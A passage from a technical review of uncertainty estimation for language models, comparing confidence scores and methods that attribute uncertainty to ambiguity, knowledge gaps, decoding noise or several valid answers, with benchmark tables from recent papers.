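Suppose a model gives four answers and three are right. Random rejection leaves the accuracy at 75% on average. The oracle rejects the wrong answer first, so the accuracy is 100% after each of three rejections, a total gain of 75 points over random rejection. A score that ranks the wrong answer as the second most doubtful rejects a right answer first, which lowers the accuracy to 67%, and then the wrong one, which raises it to 100%. Its gains over the three rejections are −8, 25 and 25, which add up to 42, so the ratio is about 42/75 = 0.56.

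### Two opposite failures

| Score, average of five models | Single-answer questions | Many-answer questions | Single-answer and ambiguous questions | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Average over samples, without grouping | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
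| Verbal confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 averages fell when the questions included any source of uncertainty besides knowledge gaps. Semantic density, the best score on single-answer questions, dropped from 0.644 to 0.379 when all three versions were mixed. It measures how much of the sampled answers' probability belongs to answers close in meaning to the model's main answer, so it is low when the samples name different things, even if all of them are correct. Verbal confidence fell most on many-answer questions, from 0.611 to 0.262.

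With all versions mixed, one of the simplest scores performed best. It averages the negative log-probability of several sampled answers without grouping them by meaning. Semantic entropy, which adds the grouping, did no better (0.425 against 0.426).

Variety among valid answers raises the uncertainty score, as the log N result predicts. The software then rejects correct answers because their scores resemble those of wrong answers.

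Ambiguity has the opposite effect when the model commits to one reading, as with the British release date of the Harry Potter film. The distributions that Goloburda and colleagues plot for Gemma 3 12B show lower uncertainty for ambiguous questions than for wrong answers to clear questions, although both should be rejected.

No threshold corrects both failures, because a looser one accepts more answers to ambiguous questions along with more of the varied correct answers, and a stricter one rejects more of both.

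The models asked for clarification or declined in only 23 of 2,695 replies to ambiguous questions. Nearly all the other replies count as errors, and they make up between about 74% and 95% of the errors in the fourth column, depending on the model. That column therefore mainly measures whether a score ranks ambiguous questions as more doubtful than clear ones answered correctly. Averages around 0.44 show that the scores partly succeed, which is better than the near-chance results that Staliūnaitė and colleagues obtained on AmbigQA would suggest, perhaps because the gaps in these questions are obvious. The rarity of clarifying questions is only limited evidence of a failing in the models, since the prompt included the instruction "Provide only the answer".

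### Results by model

Verbal confidence varied more between models than the averages suggest.

| PRR of verbal confidence | Single-answer | Many-answer | Single-answer and ambiguous | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 | 0.201 | 0.333 | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.437 | 0.338 | 0.415 | 0.312 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.572 | 0.400 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.764 | 0.076 | 0.530 | 0.347 |
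| GPT-4.1 | 0.855 | 0.295 | 0.305 | 0.320 |

On single-answer questions, GPT-4.1's verbal confidence scored 0.855, far above the model's next best score, semantic density at 0.605. But GPT-4.1 got only 28 of the 539 questions wrong, so the 0.855 is based on few errors. When ambiguous questions were added, its verbal confidence ranked 13th of the 16 scores. Verbal confidence ranked first for Qwen and Llama 70B, so these two models apparently recognised that many of the ambiguous questions were incomplete when asked to rate their answers, even though they had answered them without comment. Llama 70B's verbal confidence was almost useless on many-answer questions.

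Many-answer questions lowered the PRR mainly for the two most accurate models. The PRR of the answer's probability fell from 0.707 to 0.206 for Llama 70B and from 0.495 to 0.284 for GPT-4.1. It fell by 0.10 for Gemma and hardly changed for the other two. Dilution could explain this, since a model can spread its probability over several valid answers only if it has learned them. If so, the problem will get worse as models learn more. But GPT-4.1 made only 44 errors on these questions and Llama 70B made 83, so the estimates are rough.

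### When two scores disagree

If verbal confidence and semantic entropy fail on different questions, a disagreement between them might reveal the source of the uncertainty. High stated confidence with high entropy could mean that the question has several valid answers, as with the giant planets. Low stated confidence with low entropy could mean that the model detected an ambiguity but consistently answered one reading. Such disagreements would be informative only if the two scores agreed on most other questions.

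*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, each model chose an option and stated its confidence from 0 to 10, which was then compared with the probability the model had given that option. Across individual questions, the two scores were only weakly correlated. The correlation averaged 0.135, which means that one score accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. When the scores were first averaged within each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation rose to 0.48, so averages can suggest an agreement that is mostly missing for single answers.

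For open questions, stated confidence was compared with semantic entropy computed from five samples. Across ten models tuned to follow instructions, the correlation between stated confidence and low entropy ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 on TriviaQA and from −0.02 to 0.25 on CoQA, where the questions form a conversation about a passage.

Much of the weakness comes from how little the scores vary. Many models give 8, 9 or 10 for nearly everything, and the internal probabilities of the larger instruction-tuned models are mostly close to 1. Instruction-tuned models were also worse calibrated than their base models, with an average ECE of 0.287 compared with 0.191. The wording of the prompt also affects the scores. In a test on three models, praise such as "You are a genius" raised the average stated confidence from 8.4 to 8.8 and lowered its correlation with the internal probability from 0.27 to 0.13.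 A group of irrelevant remarks, including one about discussing philosophy with a toaster, raised the average to 8.7. Asking the model to match its stated confidence to its internal probabilities had no significant effect.

Zhang and colleagues recommend treating high stated confidence with low internal probability as a warning, and responding by abstaining or drawing more samples. This is sensible, but they did not test whether it catches more errors. The pattern also occurs when nothing is wrong. For example, on the planets question, 100% confidence and an entropy of 1.386 are both accurate. So when the two scores disagree, a user can't conclude that either is wrong.

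Even two ways of stating confidence can conflict. On SimpleQA, Tao and colleagues compared percentages with hedging phrases. They told the models to hedge when unsure and counted refusals as zero confidence. GPT-5's percentages separated right from wrong answers better than its phrases did (AUROC 0.72 against 0.53), while Claude Sonnet 4's phrases did better than its percentages (0.82 against 0.49). *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) adds that the choice of measurement can change whether verbal confidence or token probability looks better, even for identical answers. To know which score to believe, users need examples from their own task and model, marked right or wrong.

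An unexplained confidence score can be useful even when it is a weak signal. In a small test, Zhang and colleagues had gpt-4.1-nano answer each classification question 16 times and combined the answers by vote. Accuracy was 73.1% when every vote counted equally and 78.3% when each vote was weighted by the model's stated confidence.

### Reasoning models and the length of the answer

Goloburda and colleagues tested short factual questions and left out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Errors can build up over those steps, and the scores in the benchmark were designed for models that answer directly. But when Tao and colleagues let GPT-5 produce about 1,000 reasoning tokens per question instead of none, both its stated percentages and its hedging phrases became more reliable. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) follows uncertainty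 along the written steps on mathematics and logic problems, and finds that how it changes strongly predicts whether the final answer is right.

With longer outputs, however, a score may succeed only because it varies with the length of the answer. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) regresses scores for Llama 3.1 8B on output length and reports that two common measures, perplexity and average token entropy, fell as outputs got longer. Translation quality, by the usual metrics, did not depend on length, so on that task these scores wrongly make longer translations look more reliable. Length does not confound the comparison between the three versions in *Why Don't You Know?*, because each model's answers had similar lengths in all three.

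On mathematics, output length alone is a strong predictor of errors. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.93 for length on the MATH-500 problems, across eight models. The link was not stronger in reasoning models, as the researchers had predicted it would be; the AUROC averaged 0.872 with reasoning training and 0.878 without. Length probably predicts errors because hard problems take longer to work through and are also easier to get wrong. It is therefore a legitimate warning sign on the problems where a developer has measured it, but it transfers badly. Its AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.22 in every model when it was applied to a benchmark it had not been fitted on.

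More elaborate scores have to outperform this one, which needs no extra computation. After controlling for the length of the reasoning, *U-Space* (2026) found that semantic entropy outperformed plain token entropy by an average of only 0.1 points, even though it needs additional runs. Answer length also affects which method suits a task. In tests of models that take both images and text, *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that short answers were often identical in every sample, which pushed semantic entropy towards zero. On long answers, the best meaning-based score reached an AUROC of 0.74, though P(True) did better in the largest models, at 0.76.

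A benchmark can control the source of uncertainty without controlling length. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used photographs and questions from blind people, along with crowd workers' reasons for disagreeing about the answers. It selected 150 clear cases, 150 with a poor image, 150 with a vague or subjective question, and 122 in which the question and image did not fit together, mostly because the question could refer to more than one thing in the picture. It measured how well scores from nine models separated each kind of uncertain case from the clear ones.

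Semantic entropy seemed to do well at first. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its AUROC was 0.85 on poor images, 0.89 on vague questions and 0.80 on mismatches. Mismatches were the hardest kind for eight of the nine models. The good results on vague questions don't contradict the finding that ambiguity lowers uncertainty, because Goloburda and colleagues compared ambiguous questions with wrong answers, while the comparison here is with clear inputs. The team also made questions about computer-generated scenes ambiguous by editing them so that several objects fitted the description. Scores based on sampling rose more often after these edits than after harmless ones.

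The number of words in an answer is not an uncertainty score, but for Gemma 4 12B it separated poor images from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.87, better than semantic entropy at 0.77. Gemma refused to answer 71% of the questions about poor images and 3% of those about clear ones, and refusals tend to differ in length from ordinary answers. After Wang and colleagues controlled for length, the AUROC of the best sampling-based score fell to 0.67 for Gemma and to 0.51, or chance, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Other models showed no such effect. For InternVL3.5-8B, length alone was at chance, and the best score still reached 0.85 after the correction.

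Refusals are informative, but a detector that relies on them is a needlessly laborious way to notice that the model has declined to answer. Asking for short answers reduced the refusals and removed length's advantage for Gemma on poor images, so changing the prompt can change how good a score appears. Length also can't identify the source of the uncertainty, since either a blurred photograph or a vague question may lead to a long reply. Wang and colleagues tested only whether scores distinguish each kind of uncertainty from clear inputs, and a score can do that for every kind without distinguishing the kinds from one another.

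## Methods that split uncertainty by source

Methods that separate the sources of uncertainty need more than one measurement. Most change one thing, such as the wording of the question or the model that answers it, and check whether the answers change. The classical entropy split does this by comparing several versions of a model, but a company that runs a chatbot usually has only one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the measured disagreement between versions is then zero, so the formula counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric, even if the model lacks the knowledge it needs.

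### Clarifying the question

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, keep one model and vary the question instead. A second language model writes several clarifications, each of which settles on one reading of the question. The first model answers every clarified version several times. The entropy of the pooled answers then splits into two parts:

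H[q(y | x)] = I(y; c | x) + E_c[H[q(y | x, c)]]

Here c is a clarification, and q(y | x) is the average of the answer distributions for the clarified versions of the question. The mutual information I measures how much the answers differ between clarifications, and the method attributes it to ambiguity. The last term is the average entropy that remains once the question is clear, and the method attributes it to a knowledge gap. The formula has the same form as the one for several model versions, but the labels are swapped. In that formula, disagreement between model versions was the epistemic part.

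Suppose the clarifier writes two versions of the Harry Potter question, one about Britain and one about Japan. The model always gives the same date for Britain but splits evenly between two other dates for Japan. The pooled answers have shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and an entropy of 1.04. The entropy is 0 within the British version and 0.69 within the Japanese one. Their average, 0.35, measures the knowledge gap, and the remaining 0.69 of the pooled entropy measures ambiguity.

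The method has no category for output variability. The question about the giant planets needs no clarification, so every version of it is the same, and the method counts the whole 1.386 as a knowledge gap even though the model knows all four planets. Hou and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty.

The method was tested with GPT-3.5 Turbo on 200 questions from AmbigQA, where annotators had marked some questions as ambiguous. AmbigInst, a second dataset created for the study, contains deliberately ambiguous instructions written by ChatGPT.

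| AUROC for detecting ambiguity | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| The model's stated confidence that the input is ambiguous | 0.550 | 0.579 |
| Ambiguity part, clarifications by a GPT model | 0.717 | 0.813 |
| Ambiguity part, clarifications from the dataset | 0.898 | 0.967 |

The last two rows show that the clarifier is the weakest component. Many ambiguities in AmbigQA are subtle, and some are apparent only after checking Wikipedia. Detecting ambiguity therefore requires factual knowledge. Without the information that the film opened on different dates in different countries, a clarifier has no basis for identifying the country as a source of ambiguity. The 0.898 is an upper bound that deployed systems can't be expected to reach, because the dataset's clarifications come from the same annotation as its labels.

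As a further check, Hou and colleagues clarified the clarified questions again. The ambiguity part fell sharply in the second round, as it should.

Another weakness is that the method sorts answers into groups, so two answers either match or don't. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, keep the clarifications but use degrees of similarity. They compute the similarity between every pair of answers, divide the resulting matrix by the number of answers, and take the entropy of its eigenvalues, which describe how the answers spread out in different directions. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 0 for identical answers, 0.56 for a similarity of 0.5, and 0.69 for unrelated answers.

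On AmbigInst, this raised the AUROC from 0.717 to 0.864 for Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 0.697 to 0.860 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The gains on AmbigQA were smaller, from 0.635 to 0.692 for Phi-4 and from 0.595 to 0.604 for Llama 4 Maverick. With only 200 questions, the difference for Llama 4 Maverick could easily be due to chance. Detecting ambiguity in questions that real people asked remains hard, even with up to ten clarifications and ten answers to each. In tests by Staliūnaitė and colleagues, a classifier trained on hidden states reached 0.73 on AmbigQA from a single run, but it needed labelled examples.

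### Varying one stage at a time

Taparia and colleagues measure three components of uncertainty by varying the prompt, the model's parameters and the sampling one at a time, keeping everything else fixed. For each component, they collect five answers and compute the semantic entropy of those answers.

For input ambiguity, GPT-5-nano writes five paraphrases of the question, and the model answers each one, always choosing its most probable token. For knowledge gaps, five fine-tuned copies of the model answer the original question in the same way. The copies are fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and they differ only in the random seed used in training. For decoding randomness, the original model answers the original question five times with random sampling.

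One of the paper's examples shows what the last component should capture. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, correctly names John Astin as the voice of Gomez in a cartoon of *The Addams Family* when it always takes the most probable token, but it sometimes names Ted Cassidy when it samples at random. The model has the knowledge, and a different sampling setting would avoid the error.

The team measured how well each component predicts wrong answers on TriviaQA and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

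| AUROC for predicting errors | Input (paraphrases) | Knowledge (fine-tuned copies) | Decoding (repeated samples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

The best result was 0.761, from the input component for Gemma on trivia. The knowledge component was at chance there (0.498), although missing knowledge should matter most on trivia. It probably failed because the copies are too similar. They start from the same weights, and each adapter is trained for only one pass over the training questions at a low learning rate, so the copies probably repeat most of what the original model learned, including its errors.

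On GSM8K, Gemma's input component scored 0.334, far below the chance level of 0.5, so disagreement between paraphrases tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Taparia and colleagues suggest that errors in mathematics come from confident but faulty reasoning, which would explain a score near 0.5 but not one this low.

The grading may be partly responsible. The main text describes a rule that accepts an answer if it shares enough wording with the reference, but a solution can follow the reference closely and still end in the wrong number. The appendix describes a different rule, which requires the answer and the reference to entail each other. Gemma's input component also had an oddly high ECE of 0.92 after the team rescaled it to a predicted failure rate between 0 and 1. An error that large is possible only if, in the average bin, at least 92% of the answers received the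 same grade. The AUROC may therefore depend on a few answers with the other grade.

Taparia and colleagues warn that the three components don't add up to a total, unlike the two parts in Hou and colleagues' method, which do by construction. If a model slightly prefers one of two names, a new phrasing, a retrained copy or a random draw could each produce the other name, so this one weak preference would raise all three components. The largest component therefore only suggests which remedy to try first.

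The components can still be useful together. When the team divided the TriviaQA questions into low, medium and high levels of input and decoding uncertainty, the model failed on 17% of the questions that were low on both and 83% of those that were high on both. A developer could use that result to flag likely errors without accepting that the components measure what their names suggest.

### Wording and ambiguity

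Of the three names, "input ambiguity" is the most doubtful. GPT-5-nano is instructed to reword and restructure the question without changing its meaning. If it succeeds, a clear question has five clear paraphrases, and differences between the answers show that the answering model is sensitive to wording.

Taparia and colleagues illustrate the input component with the question "Which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10th December 1993?" The question and its paraphrases all give the composer, the country and the exact date, but the model's answers still differed, and the input component was 0.72. The framework recommends asking the user to clarify, which would not help here.

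The component can also miss real ambiguity. Five faithful paraphrases of the Harry Potter question all leave out the country, so the component is still 0 for a model that always assumes Britain. Paraphrases can reveal ambiguity only when a change of wording leads the model to another reading.

*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same measurement but gives it the opposite label. It treats disagreement between paraphrases as epistemic, because a model that had learned to answer the meaning of a question would not be affected by its phrasing. In tests on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, GPT-3.5 gave twelve answers to each question. The spread of the answers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.835 when all twelve were to one phrasing, and 0.874 when there were three answers to each of four phrasings. Varying the phrasing therefore improved the score without requiring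 more answers, whatever the reason for the disagreement.

Another of their results supports the epistemic label. They gave the same questions to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and measured how much of the variance in the answers came from changes in phrasing. With two phrasings and six answers per phrasing, the share on TriviaQA was 34% for the base model and 38% for the chat model. Even a model unaffected by phrasing would show about 17%, because each phrasing has only six answers. The chat model had the higher share in every configuration, on both TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Tuning a model for chat doesn't make the questions more ambiguous, so the difference must come from the model.

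Clarifying a question changes its wording as well as its meaning, so the method by Hou and colleagues can also mistake sensitivity to wording for ambiguity. On AmbigQA, the uncertainty it attributed to ambiguity averaged 0.67 for ambiguous questions but still 0.28 for clear ones. Some of that 0.28 may be sensitivity to wording, and some may come from estimating each distribution from ten samples.

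One way to avoid the dispute is to name each component after what the experimenter varied. *Understanding the Sources of Uncertainty for Large Language and Multimodal Models* uses separate terms for the prompt, the context and image preprocessing, then keeps the components that correlate best with the rate of false answers. The measurement supports the label "uncertainty due to phrasing", although "your question is ambiguous" would be more helpful to a user.

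### A second model that names the cause

In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) have a second language model read the answers and name the cause of the uncertainty in words, whereas the methods above produce numbers. They observed that answers often contain clues about why they differ. Asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model sometimes named Robert Borden, adding that he served until July, and sometimes Arthur Meighen, adding that he took office in July. Both answers were correct, and they differed because both men held the office in 1920 and the question didn't specify a date within the year.

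The procedure collects ten answers to a question and continues only if their entropy exceeds 0.89 bits (about 0.62 nats, the unit used above). A seven-to-three split between two answers falls just below this threshold, and a six-to-four split exceeds it. The second model, OpenAI's o1-mini in most of the tests, then reads the question and all ten answers. The prompt attributes the answers to a fictional person called Tom, because earlier work suggested that models judge other people's answers more reliably than their own. The second model identifies the source of the uncertainty as an unclear question, a lack of knowledge, or both. If knowledge is lacking, another prompt asks the model to name the missing concept.

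One example used a multiple-choice question about the sequence of energy transformations in a torch. Five of ten answers began with electrical energy and five with chemical energy. The second model's explanation was that some answers left out the chemical energy stored in the battery. This explanation is much more useful to a developer than the label "knowledge gap".

Nan and colleagues had no correct labels to compare these diagnoses with, so they report no accuracy. They tested the diagnoses indirectly. A model rewrote each question to remove any ambiguity, and they collected ten new answers and measured how much the entropy fell. If the diagnoses are right, entropy should fall most for questions diagnosed as unclear. They used 2,002 questions from AmbigQA and 500 from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and analysed only those above the threshold.

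| Fall in entropy after clarification | AmbigQA, Llama 3 8B | AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | OpenBookQA, Llama 3 8B | OpenBookQA, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed as unclear question | 37% | 42% | 67% | 28% |
| Diagnosed as both | 28% | 32% | 54% | 24% |
| Diagnosed as lack of knowledge | 24% | 30% | 52% | 24% |

The order is as predicted in every column, and it was the same when Llama 3 8B diagnosed its own answers. But the entropy also fell considerably for questions diagnosed as a lack of knowledge, by more than half in one case. Part of this fall probably comes from how the team selected the questions. They chose questions because ten answers happened to disagree, and ten new answers to the same questions would tend to disagree less, even without clarification. Asking the unaltered questions again would have measured this effect. The evidence for the diagnoses is therefore the difference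 between the rows, which is 4 to 15 percentage points from top to bottom.

To test whether the second model names the right missing concept, the team used physics and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. They searched the web for the concept, placed a short passage about it before the question, and had the model answer again. On the questions where GPT-4o had been uncertain, its accuracy rose from 30% to 72% in physics and from 37% to 74% in chemistry. Llama 3 8B gained only 6 points in physics and 5 in chemistry. For o1-mini, accuracy rose from 50% to 71% in physics and from 52.2% to 56.5% in chemistry. Those chemistry figures match 12 and 13 correct answers out of 23, so the gain could come from a single question.

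The large gains for GPT-4o may come more from the search than from the diagnosis. When o1-mini explained the concept without a search, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 14 points in physics and by less than half a point in chemistry. Nan and colleagues did not compare their passages with those found by searching for the question directly or for another concept from the same chapter. Those comparisons would have shown whether naming the right concept mattered.

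They also examined 40 questions by hand. The model still got 23 of them wrong after reading the passage, mostly through faulty logic or slips in multi-step calculations. The answers to one acid-base problem confused amounts with concentrations, misidentified the limiting reagent and contained arithmetic errors. The second model summarised these errors as missing knowledge of "stoichiometric calculations", which describes the topic of the question better than the cause of the errors.

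### Comparing different models

The procedure by Nan and colleagues skips any question on which all ten answers agree, but models often repeat the same error. In an example from Taparia and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B consistently named *The Gangster* as Walter Matthau's first film, although the correct answer was *The Kentuckian*. Drawing more samples from Gemma alone would not reveal the problem. Taparia and colleagues suggest that the cause is either a knowledge gap or ambiguity about whether "first film" means his first credited role or his first appearance on screen.

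A different model might disagree. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare a model's answers with one another and with those of other models. Their aleatoric part is one minus the average similarity among the model's own answers. Their total is one minus the average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers. The epistemic part is the difference:

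epistemic = total − aleatoric

Suppose a model answers "fosfomycin" ten times, one other model gives the same answer, and three others always answer "nitrofurantoin". If the similarity is 1 for the same drug and 0 for different ones, the aleatoric part is 0, and the total and the epistemic part are both 0.75.

The epistemic part can be negative. If the model says "nitrofurantoin" in 60% of its answers and "fosfomycin" in 40%, while all the other models always say "nitrofurantoin", the aleatoric part is 0.48 and the total is 0.40, so the epistemic part is −0.08. Missing knowledge can't be negative, so the epistemic part is better understood as extra disagreement with other models.

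Hamidieh and colleagues used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different company because slightly altered copies of one model would agree too often. This is probably also the problem with the fine-tuned copies above. To make the comparison fair, they took two answers from each of the five models for the total and ten answers from one model for the aleatoric part. The total predicted errors better on average than the aleatoric part on all ten datasets. The gain in AUROC was largest on HotpotQA (0.15), whose questions require combining facts from several documents. On SimpleQA, the total raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

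Disagreement between models was most informative when a model's own answers agreed. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty, the wrong ones had clearly higher epistemic uncertainty than the right ones. However, epistemic uncertainty alone was often worse than aleatoric uncertainty at selecting answers to reject, for instance on TriviaQA and AmbigQA.

A variant in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses less compute because the second model only processes the first model's answer, without generating any text. It measures how improbable the answer's words are under the second model. High values indicate likely errors, and a system can send those questions to a stronger model.

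Models also disagree when a question has several valid answers, as with the antibiotics, so this disagreement does not show a knowledge gap. Hamidieh and colleagues found that their epistemic score worked best where the correct answer was nearly unique and worst on datasets where different models succeeded on different questions, such as XSum, a news summarisation dataset where many summaries are acceptable. Like semantic entropy, the method therefore does not distinguish output variability from a knowledge gap.

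Agreement between models can also be misleading. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option more often than their general preferences among the options would predict. The excess was statistically significant for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not for Claude Opus 4.7 (p = 0.07), which shared only 12 wrong answers with GPT-4.1. The models were also confident in these shared errors. Average agreement among a model's own samples was about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude.

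Similar training data or common misconceptions could explain this. Some of the questions may also be faulty. On at least one, all four models chose the same option, but the answer key listed another. Whatever the reason, methods that compare models cannot distinguish a shared error from knowledge.

### What a source label can be checked against

The teams checked their methods against quite different standards.

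| Method | What it takes as evidence of the source | What the team checked |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues; Walha and colleagues | Answers that differ between clarifications | Match with annotators' marks for ambiguity |
| Taparia and colleagues | Answers that differ between paraphrases, copies or samples | Prediction of errors |
| Cox and colleagues | Answers that differ between paraphrases | Prediction of errors |
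| Nan and colleagues | A second model's reading of ten answers | Change in entropy or accuracy after a remedy |
| Hamidieh and colleagues | Answers that differ between models | Prediction of errors |

How well a score predicts errors can't show whether its source label is correct. If Taparia and colleagues swapped the names "input ambiguity" and "knowledge gap", every AUROC in their results would stay the same. Disagreement between paraphrases predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.761, which makes it a useful warning sign, but the claim that it measures ambiguity needs separate evidence.

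Annotators' marks of ambiguity are better evidence, but they describe the question, whereas a source label is meant to identify why a model is uncertain. A question that annotators consider ambiguous may have only one reading for the model, and the model's doubt may then come from ignorance. Nan and colleagues declined to use the marks in AmbigQA as correct labels for this reason. The marks also cover only ambiguity, not the other sources of uncertainty. Hou and colleagues concentrate on their ambiguity estimate and concede that their epistemic estimate departs from the traditional definition. Walha and colleagues tested their estimates of ambiguity and total uncertainty, but did not test their epistemic estimate separately.

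Researchers can also fix the source of uncertainty when they write the question, as in *Why Don't You Know?*. This works well for knowledge gaps but is less certain for ambiguity, because, as Goloburda and colleagues note, it is hard to tell whether a model knows an answer when the question's subject is unclear. A model that fails to name the language of "that region" may lack only the region's name, or it may not know about Dogri either. If it answers correctly in their matched version, which names the region, the missing detail was probably the problem. They used the questions to test single scores, but the same questions could also test methods meant to identify the source.

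The strictest test of these methods is possible only outside language models. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) provides 13 partly synthetic tabular datasets for which the distribution of plausible true functions is known. Researchers can therefore compute how much of a predictor's expected loss is epistemic and compare that with a method's estimate. Most methods tracked how widely the plausible functions spread but missed the predictor's systematic error. Methods that sample a language model repeatedly have a similar weakness when the model keeps making the same mistake. Nobody knows the corresponding distribution for a language model, and the Wikipedia counts that Tomov and colleagues used only roughly approximate the true distribution of answers.

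Applying a remedy comes closest to testing the cause. If the doubt came from ambiguity, a clarification should remove it and a textbook passage should not. A full test would try both remedies on every question. Nan and colleagues clarified questions from each diagnostic group, but they supplied missing knowledge only for MMLU-Pro, where they assumed the questions were clear and skipped the diagnosis. Their results therefore cannot show whether the passages would have helped as much on questions the second model diagnosed as unclear.

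## Whether knowing the source helps to correct errors

Someone who knows why a model is uncertain should be able to choose a better remedy than someone who sees only a low score. The claim that unexplained scores hinder debugging depends on this assumption. Each source of uncertainty has a proposed remedy, but the remedies can fail even when the source is correctly identified.

| Source | Proposed remedy | When the remedy fails |
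|---|---|---|
| Input ambiguity | Ask the user a clarifying question | The user can't reply, or the model doesn't know the answer to the clarified question |
| Knowledge gap | Search for evidence, or train the model further | The search returns irrelevant or conflicting passages |
| Decoding noise | Sample less randomly | The most probable answer is wrong |
| Several valid answers | Accept the variety | Some of the answers are not valid |

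*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) adds that when these aren't available, a model can fall back on abstaining if the question is ambiguous or hedging if it lacks the knowledge. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) lists four conditions for a clarifying question to be worthwhile: a direct answer would have been wrong, the user can reply, the model couldn't have found the answer without the reply, and it knows the answer to the clarified question. In its experiments, direct answers were often wrong, but the models often lacked the facts to answer the clarified question. The models also sometimes invented an ambiguity to explain answers that differed only because they were guesses.

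### Choosing a model or a score by its profile

*Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs* (Guo, Tsai and Lin, 2025) uses sources of uncertainty to help a developer choose a model or a confidence score for a new task. The four sources are the wording of the question (surface form uncertainty), its ambiguity (aleatoric), the model's limited knowledge or reasoning ability (epistemic), and slips in producing the answer, such as arithmetic mistakes (operational).

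To estimate them, the model paraphrases the question, clarifies the paraphrase if it seems unclear, answers it, and then checks and possibly revises the answer. It repeats this chain many times. The table shows what the software measures for each source and how well the measurement identifies questions that the model gets right less than 70% of the time. The AUROCs are averages over four open models.

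| Source | Measurement | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface form | Difference in wording between question and paraphrases | 0.514 | 0.611 | 0.504 |
| Aleatoric | Distance in meaning between paraphrases and clarifications | 0.526 | 0.471 | 0.448 |
| Epistemic | Entropy of the checked answers | 0.868 | 0.949 | 0.955 |
| Operational | Divergence between first and checked answers | 0.552 | 0.837 | 0.717 |

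The first two measurements are mostly near chance, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the questions being short and clear. Another likely reason is that both measurements compare versions of the question and ignore the answers. A model that rewords the question heavily gets a high surface form uncertainty even if it gives the same answer every time. The epistemic measurement succeeds partly by construction, because entropy must track errors on questions with one right answer.

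A task's profile is its four estimates, each averaged across models, and a model's profile is its four estimates, each averaged across tasks. A confidence score's profile is the mutual information between the score and each estimate, which measures how closely the score tracks that source. After rescaling, the method compares profiles by cosine similarity. For a given task, it recommends the score whose profile is most similar to the task's. It also recommends the model whose profile is least similar, on the theory that such a model is less prone to the kinds of uncertainty the task produces. To choose a score for a given task and model together, it combines the score's similarity to the task's profile with its similarity to the model's.

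Guo and colleagues tested the recommendations on four datasets, using eight scores and five models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. They graded each ranking by normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which divides each candidate's quality (accuracy for a model, AUROC for a score) by log₂(1 + rank), sums the results, and divides by the total for the perfect ranking.

| NDCG, average of four datasets | By profile | Random ranking | Worst ranking |
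|---|---|---|---|
| Score for a task | 0.966 | 0.931 | 0.831 |
| Model for a task | 0.889 | 0.844 | 0.699 |
| Score for a task and model | 0.962 | 0.928 | 0.826 |

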